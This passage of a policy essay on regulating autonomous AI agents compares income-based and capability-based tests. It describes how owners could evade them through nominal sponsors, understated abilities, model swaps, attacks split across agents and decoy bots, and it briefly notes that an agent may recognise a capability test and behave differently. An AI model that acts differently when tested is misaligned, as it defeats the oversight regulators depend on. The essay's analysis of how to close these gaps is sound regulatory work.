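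Funding also affects who must obey these rules, but not which pathogens they treat as dangerous. The U.S. government can attach conditions to its own grants, but it says that stopping such research everywhere would require a new law. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences work, including privately funded projects. One that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to do so. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, where a virus is just as dangerous. A rule for AI agents that used funding to decide which duties apply could leave a similar gap if one kind of funding carried no duties.

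The comparison between self-funding and a pathogen's transmissibility fails because an agent that can't earn may still harm many people if a sponsor funds it, whereas a pathogen that can't spread harms only the people directly exposed to it. A closer counterpart to transmissibility is how fast an agent's copies multiply compared with how fast people remove them. A rule that required both harmful ability and rapid copying would be better justified than one that required both harmful ability and income, although it would still miss a single agent that did great damage in one place.

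Pathogens are also easier to classify and track than AI agents. A laboratory strain usually changes little from month to month, and scientists applying for a grant have to describe their work in advance. An agent's owner can change its model or source of money in an afternoon without telling anyone.

### Getting round the rules

The "both" rule is the easiest to evade because an owner has to beat only one of the tests. For example, the owner of a capable agent that earns $900 a month and costs $720 to run could set up a company that collects the earnings and pays the bills. On paper the agent would then have no income and the company would be its sponsor, so the "both" rule would not flag it. The same arrangement would lower the score of the thief's agents in the table from 5 points to 2 without reducing their ability.

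Under the gate, a nominal sponsor doesn't remove the flag, but it may bring lighter duties. The registration described in *Law at the Speed of AI* would tie each agent to an identified legal person and to documents that set out what the agent may do. That is a good start, but a company with no assets can also sign such documents. An inspector would do better to ask where the company's money comes from and whether anyone there would stop paying for the agent if it did harm. If all the money comes from the agent and nobody would stop paying, the duties for a self-funding agent should apply.

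Evading the gate altogether requires hiding the agent's ability. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), a proposal for classifying robots and AI agents, uses the term "tier gaming" for cases where a manufacturer understates a system's abilities to avoid stricter duties. Its remedies are independent audits and a right for affected people to challenge a classification.

Owners can also pass the test honestly and change the agent later. Baxi would link each certificate to a digital fingerprint of the model, so that replacing or retraining the model cancels the certificate. Certified scores would also decline over time. If a score halved every six months, an agent certified at 0.8 for work that requires 0.5 would need a new audit after about four months. These measures would catch an owner who swaps in a stronger model, but not one who gives the same model a stolen password.

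Splitting up a task is harder to prevent. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and each of ten agents can do a different step 95 per cent of the time but none of the others. Each agent would score zero on a test of the whole attack. Together they would complete it about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), but every rule that tests agents one by one would clear all ten unless they also funded themselves.

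Baxi has a rule against "tier laundering", in which an agent with high permissions passes work to one without them. Under this rule, a chain of agents may take on only what its least qualified member could take on alone. The rule works if somebody has declared the attack as one task, but an attacker would present it as ten small, unrelated jobs, each within the permissions of the agent that does it. Catching this requires adding up what all of one operator's agents do, which is also the only way to catch the false invoicers.

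The "either" rule is harder to evade, since an agent has to get past both tests, but it flags so many harmless agents that the dangerous ones are harder to find. Inspectors who examined 100 of the agents flagged in the worked example would find about six dangerous ones. An attacker could lower that share with decoys. Servers for ten thousand harmless trading bots, at $6 a month each, would cost $60,000 a month, which the bots might well earn back. The share of flagged agents that were dangerous would fall from 6 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The decoys would not affect the gate, because the capability test would clear them.

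None of the rules does much about a hostile sponsor that won't cooperate. Spies won't register their agents or submit them for testing, so the duties have to fall on the companies that sell them services. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and make payments, discusses requiring the company that runs the infrastructure to carry out identity and money-laundering checks for all the agents on its platform. A state that runs its own model on its own computers would escape these checks too. The table lists the spies' agents as caught by the gate, but the gate catches them only if somebody gets the chance to test them.

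### The case for checking income alone

The best argument for a simple resource rule is that it would be easy to apply. Income leaves records with both the payer and the recipient, and anyone can see payments on a public blockchain. Measuring what an agent can do takes specialists, a controlled environment and many runs, and the agent may recognize the test and behave differently.

Suppose, again with invented prices, that an income audit costs $20 per agent. A capability test of ten runs would cost $4,000 at the Bottleneck trial's average of $400 of inference per run. Auditing all 10,000 agents would cost $200,000, or about $6,700 for each dangerous agent caught. Giving all of them the capability test would cost $40 million, or about $444,000 for each one caught. A regulator with $200,000 could audit every agent but run only 50 capability tests. If it chose those 50 agents at random, it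 would find a dangerous one less than half the time.

Running the tests in sequence saves money. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* treats the cost and harm of each test as central to choosing the order. If the regulator checks income first and tests the ability of only the 1,020 agents that fund themselves, the bill falls from $40 million to about $4.3 million. But this is the "both" rule, and it catches only 27 of the 100 dangerous agents. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that when a poor first test misses a case, the second test cannot find it, however good it is. In this example, the income check would clear 70 of the dangerous agents before anyone tested their ability.

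Capability testing also costs less if many agents are alike. Ten thousand agents may run on only a few models with a few standard sets of tools. If there were 50 combinations, testing one agent of each kind would cost $200,000, the same as auditing every agent's income. If each follow-up investigation cost $1,000, the capability test would cost about $8,700 per dangerous agent caught, compared with about $41,000 for the income check. This assumes that agents of the same kind are alike, but an owner can easily make one different by adding a new tool.

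Income can also be hard to audit. *SoK* raises the question of who the customer is when an agent controls a wallet and makes its own payments. An auditor who finds a payment to a wallet still has to find out which agent uses the wallet, and whether the money came from a stranger or from the agent's owner under another name.

An income check also has the advantage that nobody has to guess in advance what a model can do. It would not have caught the agents that OpenAI underestimated, but it might catch another underestimated agent that has started paying for its own servers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests that authorities should watch for unusual patterns in how agents obtain computing. Cloud companies already have the billing records to do this, and could refer suspicious accounts to someone able to test the agents behind them.
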